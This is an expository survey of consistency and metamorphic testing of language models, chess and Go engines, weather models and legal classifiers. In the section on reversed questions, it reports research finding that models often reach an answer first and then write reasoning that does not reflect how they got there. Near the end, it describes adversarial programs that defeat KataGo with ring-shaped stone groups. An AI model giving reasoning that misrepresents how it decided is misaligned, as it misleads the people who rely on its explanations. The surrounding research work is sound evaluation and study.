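Comparing answers was easy in early tests, because the models filled in a single missing word. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, a dataset that states the same fact in several ways. For example, a model might complete both "Dante was born in ___" and "The birthplace of Dante is ___". They measured consistency as the share of answer pairs that match exactly. If four wordings produce Florence, Florence, Florence and Rome, three of the six pairs match, so the consistency is 50%. The models often gave inconsistent answers to reworded questions, according to *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

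Exact matching fails for longer answers. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, give the example of "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite", which mean nearly the same thing but have no words in common. They kept Elazar's idea and replaced exact matching with comparisons of meaning. One method uses a second model to judge whether one answer implies the other. Another sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning and calculates the *entropy* of the groups:

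H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. The entropy is 0 if all answers mean the same thing. It is about 0.81 if three answers are Florence and one is Rome, and 2 if four answers are four different cities.

The methods were compared against the judgements of three people, who assessed whether pairs of answers to 100 questions were consistent. Entropy correlated with their judgements at 0.83, implication at 0.73 and counting shared words at only 0.26. General similarity scores can also mislead, because similar answers can contradict each other, as Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022) had pointed out in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*. For example, "The seeds are safe to eat" and "The seeds are not safe to eat" differ by only one word.

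In 2023 Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues tested models for *generator-validator consistency*, which means that a model confirms its own answers when asked separately whether they are correct. This kind of test avoids comparing two long texts. If the model replies "no", either its original answer or its verdict is wrong, but they can both be wrong even if it replies "yes".

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found a similar conflict in mathematics. Models solving hard problems sometimes used a plainly illogical step to reach the right answer. When asked about that step in a separate run, the same model classified it as illogical.

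### Repeating the identical prompt

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the *temperature* controls how often it picks an unlikely word. Suppose a model gives one answer to a question with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. Two runs of the identical prompt will then disagree with probability

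2p(1 − p).

For p = 0.9, this is 18%, so a tester who rewords the question and finds that 18% of the answers change may have measured only this randomness.

The control is to run the identical prompt twice and compare the two violation rates. For example, a tester has 1,000 questions. When the model gets each question twice in the same words, its two answers differ for 100 of them (10%). When the second copy is a paraphrase, they differ for 170 (17%). So rewording added about 70 disagreements, or 7 percentage points. The standard error of that difference, if we treat the two comparisons as independent, is

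√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000 + 0.17 × 0.83 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 points, so the true effect of rewording is probably between 4 and 10 points.

The other 100 disagreements still reveal errors wherever a question has only one correct answer. The control helps explain the violations, but it doesn't lower the minimum error rate they imply.

The rates of 10% and 17% come from *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), whose 36 relations include one that repeats the prompt unchanged. The repeated prompts and the paraphrases covered different mixes of tasks, so the difference of 7 points is only a rough estimate.

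The effect of rewording can vary a lot between models. Raj and colleagues compared answers to paraphrases with answers to one unchanged question at different temperatures:

| Model | Pairs of answers that agree, same wording | Pairs that agree, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3) | 82.1% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 23.6% | 20.7% |

Rewording greatly reduced agreement for text-davinci-003 but made little difference for Llama 2, whose answers varied almost as much without it. A tester who saw only the last column would have attributed the variation in both models' answers to the rewording.

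Testers can also remove most of the randomness by making the model always pick the most probable word. In the 2022 study by Raj and colleagues, this raised the agreement between answers to paraphrases from 54.0% to 62.2% for GPT-3, and from 14.2% to 37.6% for OPT-2.7B, a much smaller model. But it also hides uncertainty. If one answer has a probability of 51% and another 49%, the model will give the first every time, until a trivial rewording makes the second more probable. Even at this setting, identical prompts can produce different answers because of differences in hardware and software, as Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies.

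### Half a million tests with LLMORPH

In the largest study of its kind, Cho and colleagues went through 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language software, and collected 191 different relations for 24 tasks. They then built LLMORPH, a tool that implements 36 of the relations.

They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things. With 1,000 examples per task, this produced 561,267 tests.

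The paper on the tool *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes an example in which GPT-4o was given a passage stating that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and asked which features glaciers form. The passage doesn't contain the answer, so GPT-4o correctly answered "unknown". When the tool added random spaces, the answer changed to "cirque".

On average, 18% of the tests ended in a violation. GPT-4 had the lowest rate (14%), followed by Llama (18%) and Hermes (21%). The rates varied much more between metamorphic relations than between models. The highest was 80%, for a relation that swaps two things in a one-way relationship. For example, if a model says that Anna is Ben's mother, it should describe Ben as Anna's child when the names are swapped. Models almost never broke the rule that if A implies B and B implies C, then A must not contradict C. This rule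 is easy to satisfy because both "A implies C" and "no clear relation" are acceptable answers.

Many of the violations were false alarms. Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 by hand and judged 62% of them to be real errors. The rest had several causes:

- **The change altered the question too much or too little.** This was the most common cause. In one case, a tool that adds spelling mistakes turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?"
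- **The program that compared the answers made a mistake.** It scored how similar two answers were and treated them as equivalent above 0.8. It often failed to match "unknown" with a longer statement that the passage didn't contain the answer, which caused 31% of the false alarms in question answering.
- **Both answers were right.** Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. Cases like this caused 24% of the false alarms in the task of naming relations.

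If the 62% applied to all violations, about 11% of the tests would have revealed a real error, instead of 18%. This figure is rough because the researchers checked three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so rare kinds counted as much as common ones. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% across combinations of relation and task. Earlier studies of language software reported shares from 0% to 57%, so large language models don't seem to make the problem much worse.

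Cho and colleagues also reran all 99,099 tests that had produced violations nine more times. In 62% of cases the violation occurred in at least six of the ten runs, and in 28% it occurred in all ten. They concluded that the violations weren't just due to randomness. This is reasonable for many of them, but rerunning a test can't replace the repeated-prompt control. If a model picks one of ten answers at random, two runs will disagree 90% of the time whether or not the tester changes the question, so the violation will recur in most reruns.

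Persistence across runs didn't separate real errors from false alarms either. Among the violations checked by hand, 21% of the real errors and 23% of the false alarms occurred in all ten runs. The share was 46% where the tool had spoiled the question, which makes sense because the question stays spoiled in every run.

### Stable scores and unstable answers

Faghih and colleagues tried to prevent false alarms by checking the paraphrases first. GPT-4.1 mini wrote them, and a filter removed those that shared too many words with the original. GPT-4.1 mini then checked that both versions asked for the same information, and another model checked that each implied the other. Human reviewers examined about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and agreed that 92% to 98% asked the same thing, depending on the dataset.

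They tested 13 models, always taking the most probable word. The results for GPT-4.1 show what an overall score can hide:

| Questions | Correct on the original wording | Correct by majority across wordings | Original and majority results differ | Results differ between any wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
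| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 94.4% | 90.9% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

On the short factual questions, almost 14% of the questions got a different result, but accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. About as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so the changes had little effect on the overall score.

For the two factual datasets, the researchers counted "not attempted" as a third result, besides right and wrong. Qwen 3 1.7B, a small model, answered about 1% of the short factual questions correctly, but its original and majority results differed for 22% of them. Nearly all of these differences must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

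Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found similar instability in multiple-choice tests. They gave 34 models each question in its original wording and in five paraphrases. On average, 15% to 30% of questions got at least two different answers. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases, but their ranking hardly changed. The original benchmarks can therefore still help people choose between models, but they should expect somewhat worse performance when users phrase questions in their own words.

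These models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the exact rates are out of date. But newer models still fail tests of simple relations between questions, as GPT-5.6 Luna often did in Yoon and colleagues' negation tests.

### Changed numbers and reversed questions

Arithmetic problems allow much stricter relations than ordinary text. Take the problem "Maya buys 12 eggs and breaks 5. How many are left?" Changing Maya to Omar or adding that the eggs are brown must leave the answer at 7. Changing 12 to 20 must raise the answer by 8. If the tester writes the formula (eggs bought minus eggs broken), a program can generate thousands of variants with known answers, and the metamorphic test becomes an ordinary test that compares each output with the correct answer.

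GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark, used variants like these. According to Faghih and colleagues, small changes and irrelevant clauses caused large differences in performance. The models tested are now long out of date. When Faghih and colleagues changed only the wording of school arithmetic problems, average accuracy fell for all 13 models they tested, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. The models may have seen the original problems during training. A few of the paraphrases may also have been faulty, and an error rate of even 2% to 8% could explain much of a drop this small. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks of the paraphrases didn't change their conclusions.

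Arcuschin and colleagues used pairs of reversed questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" If X and Y aren't equal, one answer must be yes and the other no. They generated 4,834 pairs on topics such as film release dates and the locations of places, and removed pairs where the same answer to both questions could be defended.

In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered no, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Over 200 runs of each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63%.

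The repeated runs matter because a single contradictory pair could be an accident. The main experiment collected ten answers to each question and counted a pair only if it met three conditions:

1. The model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other.
2. Across all questions of that type, the model leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 points.
3. The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

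A model whose answers were coin flips would still meet the first condition about 4% of the time. The researchers therefore collected 100 answers per question from eight of the models with low rates. On average, 76% of the counted pairs still qualified.

GPT-4o mini had the highest rate of the 15 models, at 13.49%. Claude 3.5 Haiku had 7.42%, DeepSeek R1 0.37% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had two such pairs (0.04%) when it could reason at length before answering. These aren't error rates, because the conditions leave out small differences and questions that a model gets wrong without leaning either way.

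A model that answers no to both questions in a pair must be wrong about one, but the contradiction alone doesn't show why. Arcuschin and colleagues argue that the model often leans towards an answer first and then produces reasons for it, so its written reasoning doesn't show how it reached the answer. They acknowledge that reversing a question might instead change which facts the model recalls. They also found suggestive evidence for their own explanation. There were signs of the leaning inside the models before the reasoning began, and in some cases a model gave a film different release dates for the two questions, in a way that supported the same answer both times.

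### Whether consistency predicts accuracy

In both papers, Raj and colleagues found little support on TruthfulQA for using consistency to estimate accuracy without labels. In the 2022 paper, the correlations between measures of consistency and accuracy ranged from −0.25 to 0.11 for OPT-2.7B. In the 2023 paper, they again concluded that the two don't correlate, although one pair of measures reached 0.44 for text-davinci-003.

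There are two reasons to interpret this result cautiously. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception, and a model that has learned the misconception will repeat it however the question is worded. Also, neither of the two automatic measures of accuracy can have been very precise, because they correlated with each other at only 0.41 to 0.48.

Lunardi and colleagues compared accuracy and consistency across models instead of across questions. Among models with more than 15 billion *parameters* (adjustable numbers), the more accurate ones were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51. This may be because some weak models picked the same option number for every question, which would make them perfectly consistent, like a sine program that always returns 0. In the paper's accuracy table, six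 of the weakest models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, as they would if they answered this way.

The LLMORPH results allow another comparison, because Cho and colleagues also had labels for the original questions. Their published proportions give the share of original answers that didn't match the label:

| Task | Mismatches when the relation held | Mismatches when it was violated |
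|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 24% | 25% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 28% | 32% |
| Sentiment | 18% | 19% |
| Relations between people or things | 86% | 88% |

(The last row is so high partly because the labels allow only one relation where several may be correct.)

Within each task, a violation gives almost no indication of whether the original answer was wrong. In many cases the error is probably in the answer to the changed question, which had no label. Violations are even harder to interpret because some are false alarms, and because some relations expect a different answer, so a violation means that the answer stayed the same.

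This seems to conflict with *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, where inconsistent answers were much more likely to be wrong. The difference is probably due to the tests. That study compared several slightly changed versions of a question, while LLMORPH often ran one follow-up per test and included changes as drastic as deleting keywords. A tester who wants to use consistency as a warning sign should first measure how well it works on labelled questions of the same kind. The 2026 paper *Is This Your Final Answer?* proposes checking whether an answer stays the same in different contexts, and compares this with paraphrasing, repeated sampling and the model's stated confidence.

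Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Raj and colleagues collected a model's answers to several paraphrases, then showed it those answers and asked it to choose the best. For text-davinci-003, agreement between paraphrases rose from 53.9% to 88.9%, but one accuracy score fell from 42.1 to 41 and the other rose only from 43.9 to 45.5. Part of the gain in agreement came from the method itself, because the model chose from the same list of answers each time.

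### Models that write and judge the tests

People can't write or check half a million tests, so language models do much of the writing and checking. A model that helps create a test and is then tested on it may make the same mistake twice. Hermes 2 wrote the more complicated changes for LLMORPH and was also one of the three models under test. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases for Faghih and colleagues, judged them, and was tested on them. If it misunderstood a question, it might write a bad paraphrase, approve it, and then answer both versions consistently, which is why the human review of 1,250 pairs is important.

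Lunardi and colleagues had no such review and relied on indirect evidence. The number of different answers to a question grew as they added paraphrases, and they took this as a sign that the paraphrases were varied but kept the meaning. But adding a paraphrase can never reduce the number of different answers, and a bad paraphrase would increase it too. Average accuracy was the same on the first paraphrase as on the last, which is slightly better evidence. They plan manual checks.

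Even a fluent paraphrase can change how certain a statement sounds. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies this problem in models including GPT-5.4 nano. If "the drug may cause headaches" becomes "the drug causes headaches", the correct answer to a question about the drug can change, and the test will then attribute the paraphrasing model's error to the model being tested.

Model judges are more reliable when the decision is simple. Arcuschin and colleagues used a model to decide whether each piece of reasoning supported yes or no. They repeated this for three of the models with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the two judges agreed on 99.3% of the responses. Agreement was only moderate on classifying what had gone wrong in the reasoning.

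Models can also propose metamorphic relations. *Metamorphic Relation Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which researchers asked GPT-3.5 for relations to test the parking module of a self-driving car. The quality of the relations depended on how complex the system was, how precisely the researchers described the situation, and how many relations they asked for. A person still had to check that each relation was valid. Today's models would surely do better, but a rare exception to a plausible relation is hard for anyone to spot, as Xie and colleagues' mistake about rescaling showed.

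### Generated code and agents

When a model writes code, the tester can compare what two programs do instead of their text. For example, a tester can ask in two different ways for a function that sorts a list of names. The two functions may look very different, but the tester can run both on 1,000 lists and compare the results. This combines a metamorphic test of the model with a differential test of its programs. If the request was precise and the results differ, at least one function is wrong. Both functions may be correct if the request left open whether capital letters matter.

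Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, expects fewer false alarms with code because code either compiles or doesn't, and either passes its tests or fails. Terragni also suggests relations for *agents*, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as search engines. For example, if several agents work on independent parts of a task, the order in which they run shouldn't change the final answer.

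Zheng and colleagues list agents and code generation among the areas where researchers now use metamorphic testing. Agents make the repeated-prompt control more important and more expensive to run. If each step has a 1% chance of going differently, two 20-step runs from the same prompt will diverge about 18% of the time. Comparing results instead of steps also helps, because two agents can book the same flight after visiting different websites, and a step-by-step comparison would wrongly report a violation.

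### From a violation to a repair

A violation seldom leads directly to a repair, because no single parameter among a language model's billions makes it answer "cirque" when a few spaces are added to its input. Terragni lists rewriting the prompt, filtering the outputs, adding safeguards around the model, and training it further as possible responses, but the violation doesn't show which of these would work.

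A repair can also improve the measured result without solving the problem. Faghih and colleagues had models write several paraphrases of a question before answering it. They report that this improved performance for six of seven models, because the share of correct answers rose. But for some models the share of wrong answers rose much more:

| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Not attempted, before and after |
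|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly just attempted more questions, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% before the change to 15% after. GPT-4.1's gain looks real but small.

Metamorphic tests are more useful for noticing that something has changed. Terragni recommends running the same set whenever the model or the prompt changes and tracking the violation rate. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests, and the violation rate rises from 18% to 23% after someone edits the prompt. Some of the violations are false alarms, but if the test questions are the same, spoiled questions can't explain the increase. The increase is also nearly three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance.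 The company can therefore start by examining that edit, though it doesn't yet know what is wrong.

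## Consistency checks on systems stronger than their judges (2022–2026)

People can't look up the right answer for most of a chess engine's judgments, the way they can when a language model names two different capitals for the same country. An engine might give White a 62% chance of winning a complicated position, and even the world champion couldn't say whether the right figure is 62% or 50%. People can see that the engine wins its games, but a win doesn't show which of its judgments were wrong.

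A consistency check requires much less knowledge. A beginner knows that swapping the colours of all the pieces, along with whose turn it is, swaps the two players' chances. If the engine's evaluations don't swap too, the beginner can tell that at least one of them is wrong, even though the engine is a far stronger player.

### Meaningless stones on a Go board

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, 2022) looked for errors like this in Go, a game in which two players place stones on a grid and try to surround territory. In the programs they tested, a neural network estimates the player's chance of winning and suggests moves. The program then runs *simulations*, which look ahead along the most promising lines of play, and revises the estimate and suggestions.

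Slightly darkening a photograph of an animal doesn't change which animal it shows, but most changes to a Go board affect the game. Lan and colleagues therefore added one or two stones where they should not change the best move or the chance of winning, usually inside territory that one player already controls.

They found such places automatically with an "examiner", the program KataGo running 800 simulations. A stone counted as meaningless if playing it instead of passing changed the examiner's estimate of the winning chances by no more than 10 percentage points. The test exposed an error if the tested program's estimate was roughly right for the original position but off by at least 50 points for the altered one.

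Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions, too many for the examiner to evaluate. The examiner's two estimates can differ by at most 10 points, and the program's estimate must differ from the second by at least 50. The program's estimate must therefore differ by at least 40 points from the first, which the examiner has already calculated. Checking this condition before having the examiner evaluate the altered positions eliminated more than 99% of them.

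The table shows how often the search succeeded against KataGo itself, in 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program, had played against itself:

| Simulations per move | Games with a badly wrong estimate | Games with a losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

These figures give the share of games in which the search found at least one bad position among hundreds of thousands, so they aren't error rates, and 68% of 19 games is only 13 games. But some of the mistakes were glaring. In one position, KataGo should have captured a large group of white stones, but when two meaningless stones were added, it saved four of its own stones instead.

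Three amateur players reviewed 100 examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and agreed on the rest after more discussion. They could always see that a move was a mistake when the network had chosen it without looking ahead, but in only 70% of cases when the program had used simulations. For the other 30%, the evidence of an error came from a stronger engine, which isn't available when testing the strongest one.

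### Four checks on a chess engine

Fluri and colleagues avoided this problem by using relations that follow from the rules of chess. They tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar in design to AlphaZero. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win), and by default it searched 400 *nodes*, or positions, before giving a rating.

The table shows how often two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount:

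| Check | What shouldn't change the rating | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | Playing the engine's own choice of move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

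(The ratings before and after a move take opposite players' points of view, so one of them needs its sign reversed.)

The 400,000 positions came from the middle of master-level games. Rotating the board preserves a position's value only if there are no pawns, which move in one direction, and neither side can castle. Such positions are rare in real games, so the researchers generated 200,000 at random, each with the same four pieces for both sides. They compared several rotations and reflections of each position and recorded the largest difference, so this check had more chances to find an inconsistency than the others.

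The recommended-move relation is only approximate because an engine's evaluations become more certain as a game approaches its end. Small differences are therefore normal, and Fluri and colleagues didn't count them as failures.

A large difference shows that at least one estimate is far off. In one master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook. After the rook move, it gave Black 0%. Leela rates a position by rating the best move it has found there, so both figures estimate Black's chances after the same move. They differ by 68 points, so by the d/2 bound at least one is off by 34 points or more. The rook move let White force checkmate, so the 0% was about right and the first figure was off by about 68 points, twice the bound.

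### More search and better search

Searching longer makes an engine stronger, and it also made Leela more consistent, though slowly. When Fluri and colleagues raised the search from 400 to 3,200 nodes, recommended-move failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a difference counted as a failure. The decline was nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales. If that trend continued, cutting failures by a factor of 100 would take roughly 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

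A chess player responded to Fluri and colleagues' post about the work by objecting that Leela might not be superhuman with so few nodes. The player's copy of Leela found the winning move in one of the published failures after about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds. The researchers replied that an outside test had rated a 2021 version at about 3,000 Elo with 100 nodes and 3,300 with 1,000, above any human's rating. The player then accepted that Leela was almost certainly superhuman at hundreds of nodes. The player's result still matters to anyone who can let Leela search for a few more seconds.

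Testers can also search better. Most of the experiments drew positions at random, which is inefficient when failures are rare. For the rotation check, Fluri and colleagues tried a *genetic algorithm*. It starts with 1,000 random boards and keeps those whose ratings change most when rotated. It then swaps pieces between pairs of them, makes small random changes, and repeats this for up to 20 generations. Both methods examined 50,000 positions, with Leela searching 1,600 nodes:

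| Method | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 15.0% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Guided search (three runs) | 8.5–8.9% | 0.9–1.2% | 0.2–0.5% | 0.08–0.2% |

Guided search found fewer small failures than random sampling but more large ones. Fluri and colleagues describe the gain as up to nine times, and one run exceeded that, but 0.01% of 50,000 positions is only about five, so the exact ratio is unreliable. Only the percentages from random sampling estimate how often Leela fails on positions of this kind.

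### Stockfish and the order of moves

Fluri and colleagues also found failures of all four checks in Stockfish, a leading engine with a different search method. They tested a version that evaluates positions with a neural network and an older one that uses expert-written rules. To match Leela's strength, they gave the neural network version about 81,000 nodes of search and the older one about 4.1 million.

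The older version was more consistent, but probably because it searched more. On the board transformation check, its ratings differed by more than 0.5 for 0.4% of positions, against 1.8% for the neural network version. When the researchers cut its search to 81,000 nodes, its failure rate rose to 6.9%. (These rates aren't comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish reports a certain win much more readily.)

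In *Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2023), Méndez and colleagues also reported many violations in Stockfish. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues reproduced the results in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025) but questioned the conclusion. The original tests let Stockfish look only 10 half-moves ahead, and many of the positions were random or artificial. Four titled players told Martin and colleagues that this depth was never enough, and some said they usually let an engine look 25 or 30 half-moves ahead.

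At search depths of 15 and 20 half-moves, violations of the mirror relation became slightly more common on the original positions. But on 21,000 positions from real games, violations became rare at a depth of 20 unless the tester counted very small differences. For each of 200 realistic positions, the researchers also found a depth beyond which the violations disappeared.

Martin and colleagues traced many of the violations to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. Stockfish saves time by skipping lines of play that can't beat the best one it has found so far, and which lines it skips depends on which it tried first. Reflecting the board changes the order of the legal moves, which changes the result of a shallow search. They edited the program to use matching orders for both boards. At a depth of 10, this removed 95% of the differences on random positions and 64% on positions from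 real games. At a depth of 20, it removed only 10% and 5%, though it removed about half under a looser criterion.

They concluded that the behaviour is a feature and not a bug, since making the order symmetrical would slow Stockfish down without making it play better. That is a good reason for Stockfish's developers to leave the code alone, but correct code can still produce a wrong evaluation. In a game by the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, Stockfish at a depth of 20 put White ahead by 0.66 pawns. On the mirrored board, where the colours are swapped, it put Black ahead by 2.17. The difference is 1.51 pawns, and one of the players interviewed said that a change of only 0.4 or 0.5 could be critical in some openings. The two evaluations agreed from a depth of about 25, so a player can resolve such a conflict by letting the engine run longer.

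### Language models and weather models

Stockfish judges chess positions much better than language models do, so here a tester has an oracle, or something close to one. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) used Stockfish this way in *Beyond Accuracy: A Geometric Stability Analysis of Large Language Models in Chess Evaluation*. They gave six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 pairs of pawnless positions, with one board in each pair rotated by 180 degrees.

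All six models failed badly. Even the best rated the two positions within three pawns of each other in only 10.6% of the pairs, and the models often declared the rotated position illegal. Excluding those refusals and averaging the rest would have left only 32 of the 500 pairs for one model and produced a misleading ranking.

In 223 of the pairs, the positions weren't strictly equivalent because the original allowed castling and the rotated one didn't. The researchers kept a pair only if Stockfish rated the two positions within 0.8 pawns of each other, so castling can't explain differences of three pawns or more.

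Across four other kinds of change, the more consistent models were also closer to Stockfish's ratings. The rankings by consistency and accuracy differed only in the order of the top two models, with GPT-5.1 the most consistent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most accurate. This fits what Lunardi and colleagues found for larger models on multiple-choice questions, though six models is a small sample and newer models have since overtaken all of them.

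A weather model's forecasts are easy to check against the weather that follows, but it's harder to tell whether the model has learned how the atmosphere works. *WP-MIP* (2026), a project that compares AI and physics-based weather models, gives negative rainfall as an example of physically impossible output, and a rule against it is a partial oracle.

*An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) describes something closer to a directional test. Partway through a 60-day forecast, the researchers gave each of four AI models perfect information about one variable, such as wind, and checked whether its predictions of the other variables improved. Two models passed the correction on sensibly, even in the tropics, while others still needed work. For decades, most scientists had assumed that such corrections mostly fail in the tropics, despite a 1969 prediction to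 the contrary. A tester who saw a model fail there might therefore have concluded that the relation being tested was wrong, rather than the model.

### Judgments about people

The oracle problem takes a different form in court, because lawyers and judges often disagree about the right decision. Fluri and colleagues ran two legal experiments.

The first used a version of BERT that reads the facts of a case and predicts whether it involves a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights. It was right on about 82% of labelled test cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded one fact in each of 500 cases, and the researchers checked that the meaning hadn't changed. When they chose the fact at random, the prediction changed only when the predicted probability of a breach had been close to 50%.

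They then reworded the fact to which the model gave the most weight, which they identified from its internal calculations. This reversed half of the model's findings of no breach, but only 7% of its findings of a breach. Rewording random facts would have made the model look reliable. The difference between the two rates also shows that the model leaned towards finding a breach, which someone bringing a case might exploit by choosing the wording carefully.

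In the second experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to release suspects on bail, based on 1,560 real criminal records. For each suspect, the researchers created five versions with a worse record and five with a better one, for example by adding an earlier crime or replacing a serious charge with a minor one. A worse record should never make release more likely.

They chose bail decisions because the relation is less certain for predictions of reoffending. It's conceivable, though unlikely, that beyond some number of crimes, another one lowers the chance of reoffending, but it would still be unfair to reward a suspect for committing it.

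The model broke the relation for 78 of the 1,560 suspects (5%). In most of these cases, it did not switch to releasing the suspect when the record got worse. The model sometimes answered "undecided", although the prompt told it to say yes or no, and a change from "no" to "undecided" for a worse record counted as a violation. Only ten suspects had a complete reversal, three from no to yes and seven from yes to no. Some randomness remains even at temperature 0, which could also explain a few reversals among 15,600 altered records.

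Fluri and colleagues think the model did fairly well because each record contained only a few facts, so it could apply a simple rule. A simple rule, such as refusing bail to everyone, can still be unjust.

### How much a rare failure should lower trust

Fluri and colleagues list four limits of their method. One is that strong systems rarely fail, so random testing may find no failures. Another is that some relations may not hold, because a reworded question can have a slightly different meaning even after a person has checked it.

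The third arises when a prediction affects what it predicts. Suppose a trusted system announces a 10% chance that a bank will fail, customers stay calm, and the true chance remains 10%. If it had announced 90%, customers would have rushed to withdraw their money, and the true chance would have risen to 90%. Two copies of the system could give these two answers to the same question, and a consistency check would report an error even though either answer would be right if it were the one announced.

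The last limit is that a system can pass the tests and still be wrong, like the models that gave consistent wrong answers in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*.

Although the failures are often very rare, Fluri and colleagues say that a single violation shows a system can't be trusted to always be correct, and they regard such flaws as a major barrier to using current models for critical decisions. The first claim is true but needs very little evidence, since no human expert is always correct either. Whether the second follows depends on how people use the system.

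A failure that is rare for one decision can be fairly common over many. Leela's rating of the position changed by more than 0.5 after its own recommended move in 0.03% of positions. If these failures occurred at random, a game in which Leela made 40 moves would contain one about 1.2% of the time, or once in roughly 80 games. Leela still beats people, because a human opponent usually can't predict a failure or take full advantage of it. For a medical or legal system that makes thousands of decisions, one serious error in 80 cases might be unacceptable, or it might be far fewer than the people it replaced would make. Fluri and colleagues give no comparable figures for human judges, so we can't tell from their bail results which is true.

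Rare failures matter much more when somebody is looking for them. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes programs trained to beat KataGo, which they do by building ring-shaped groups of stones that it handles badly. KataGo's developer added positions from these games to its training data, but after the researchers retrained their attacker, it still won 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. People can handle these groups easily. An ordinary opponent would seldom create one, so KataGo's record in normal play showed little sign of the weakness.

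A low violation rate gives little assurance of accuracy either. The 0.03% figure implies only that at least 0.015% of the ratings were off by more than 0.25, and the true share could be far higher. The violations are good evidence against relying on a single unchecked judgment where an error would be very serious, but they don't show whether the system is worse than the available alternatives.

### When a machine can check the answer

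In mathematics, people can now confirm results that they couldn't have found and don't yet fully understand. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the prime numbers. The proof, which Alpöge found with the company's model Claude, is about 17 million lines long. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of its arguments.

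People can know that a proof written in Lean is correct without understanding it. Lean is a programming language that makes every step of a proof explicit. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows logically from basic axioms. The kernel is an oracle for proofs by people or machines, however much stronger the author is than the people who run the check.

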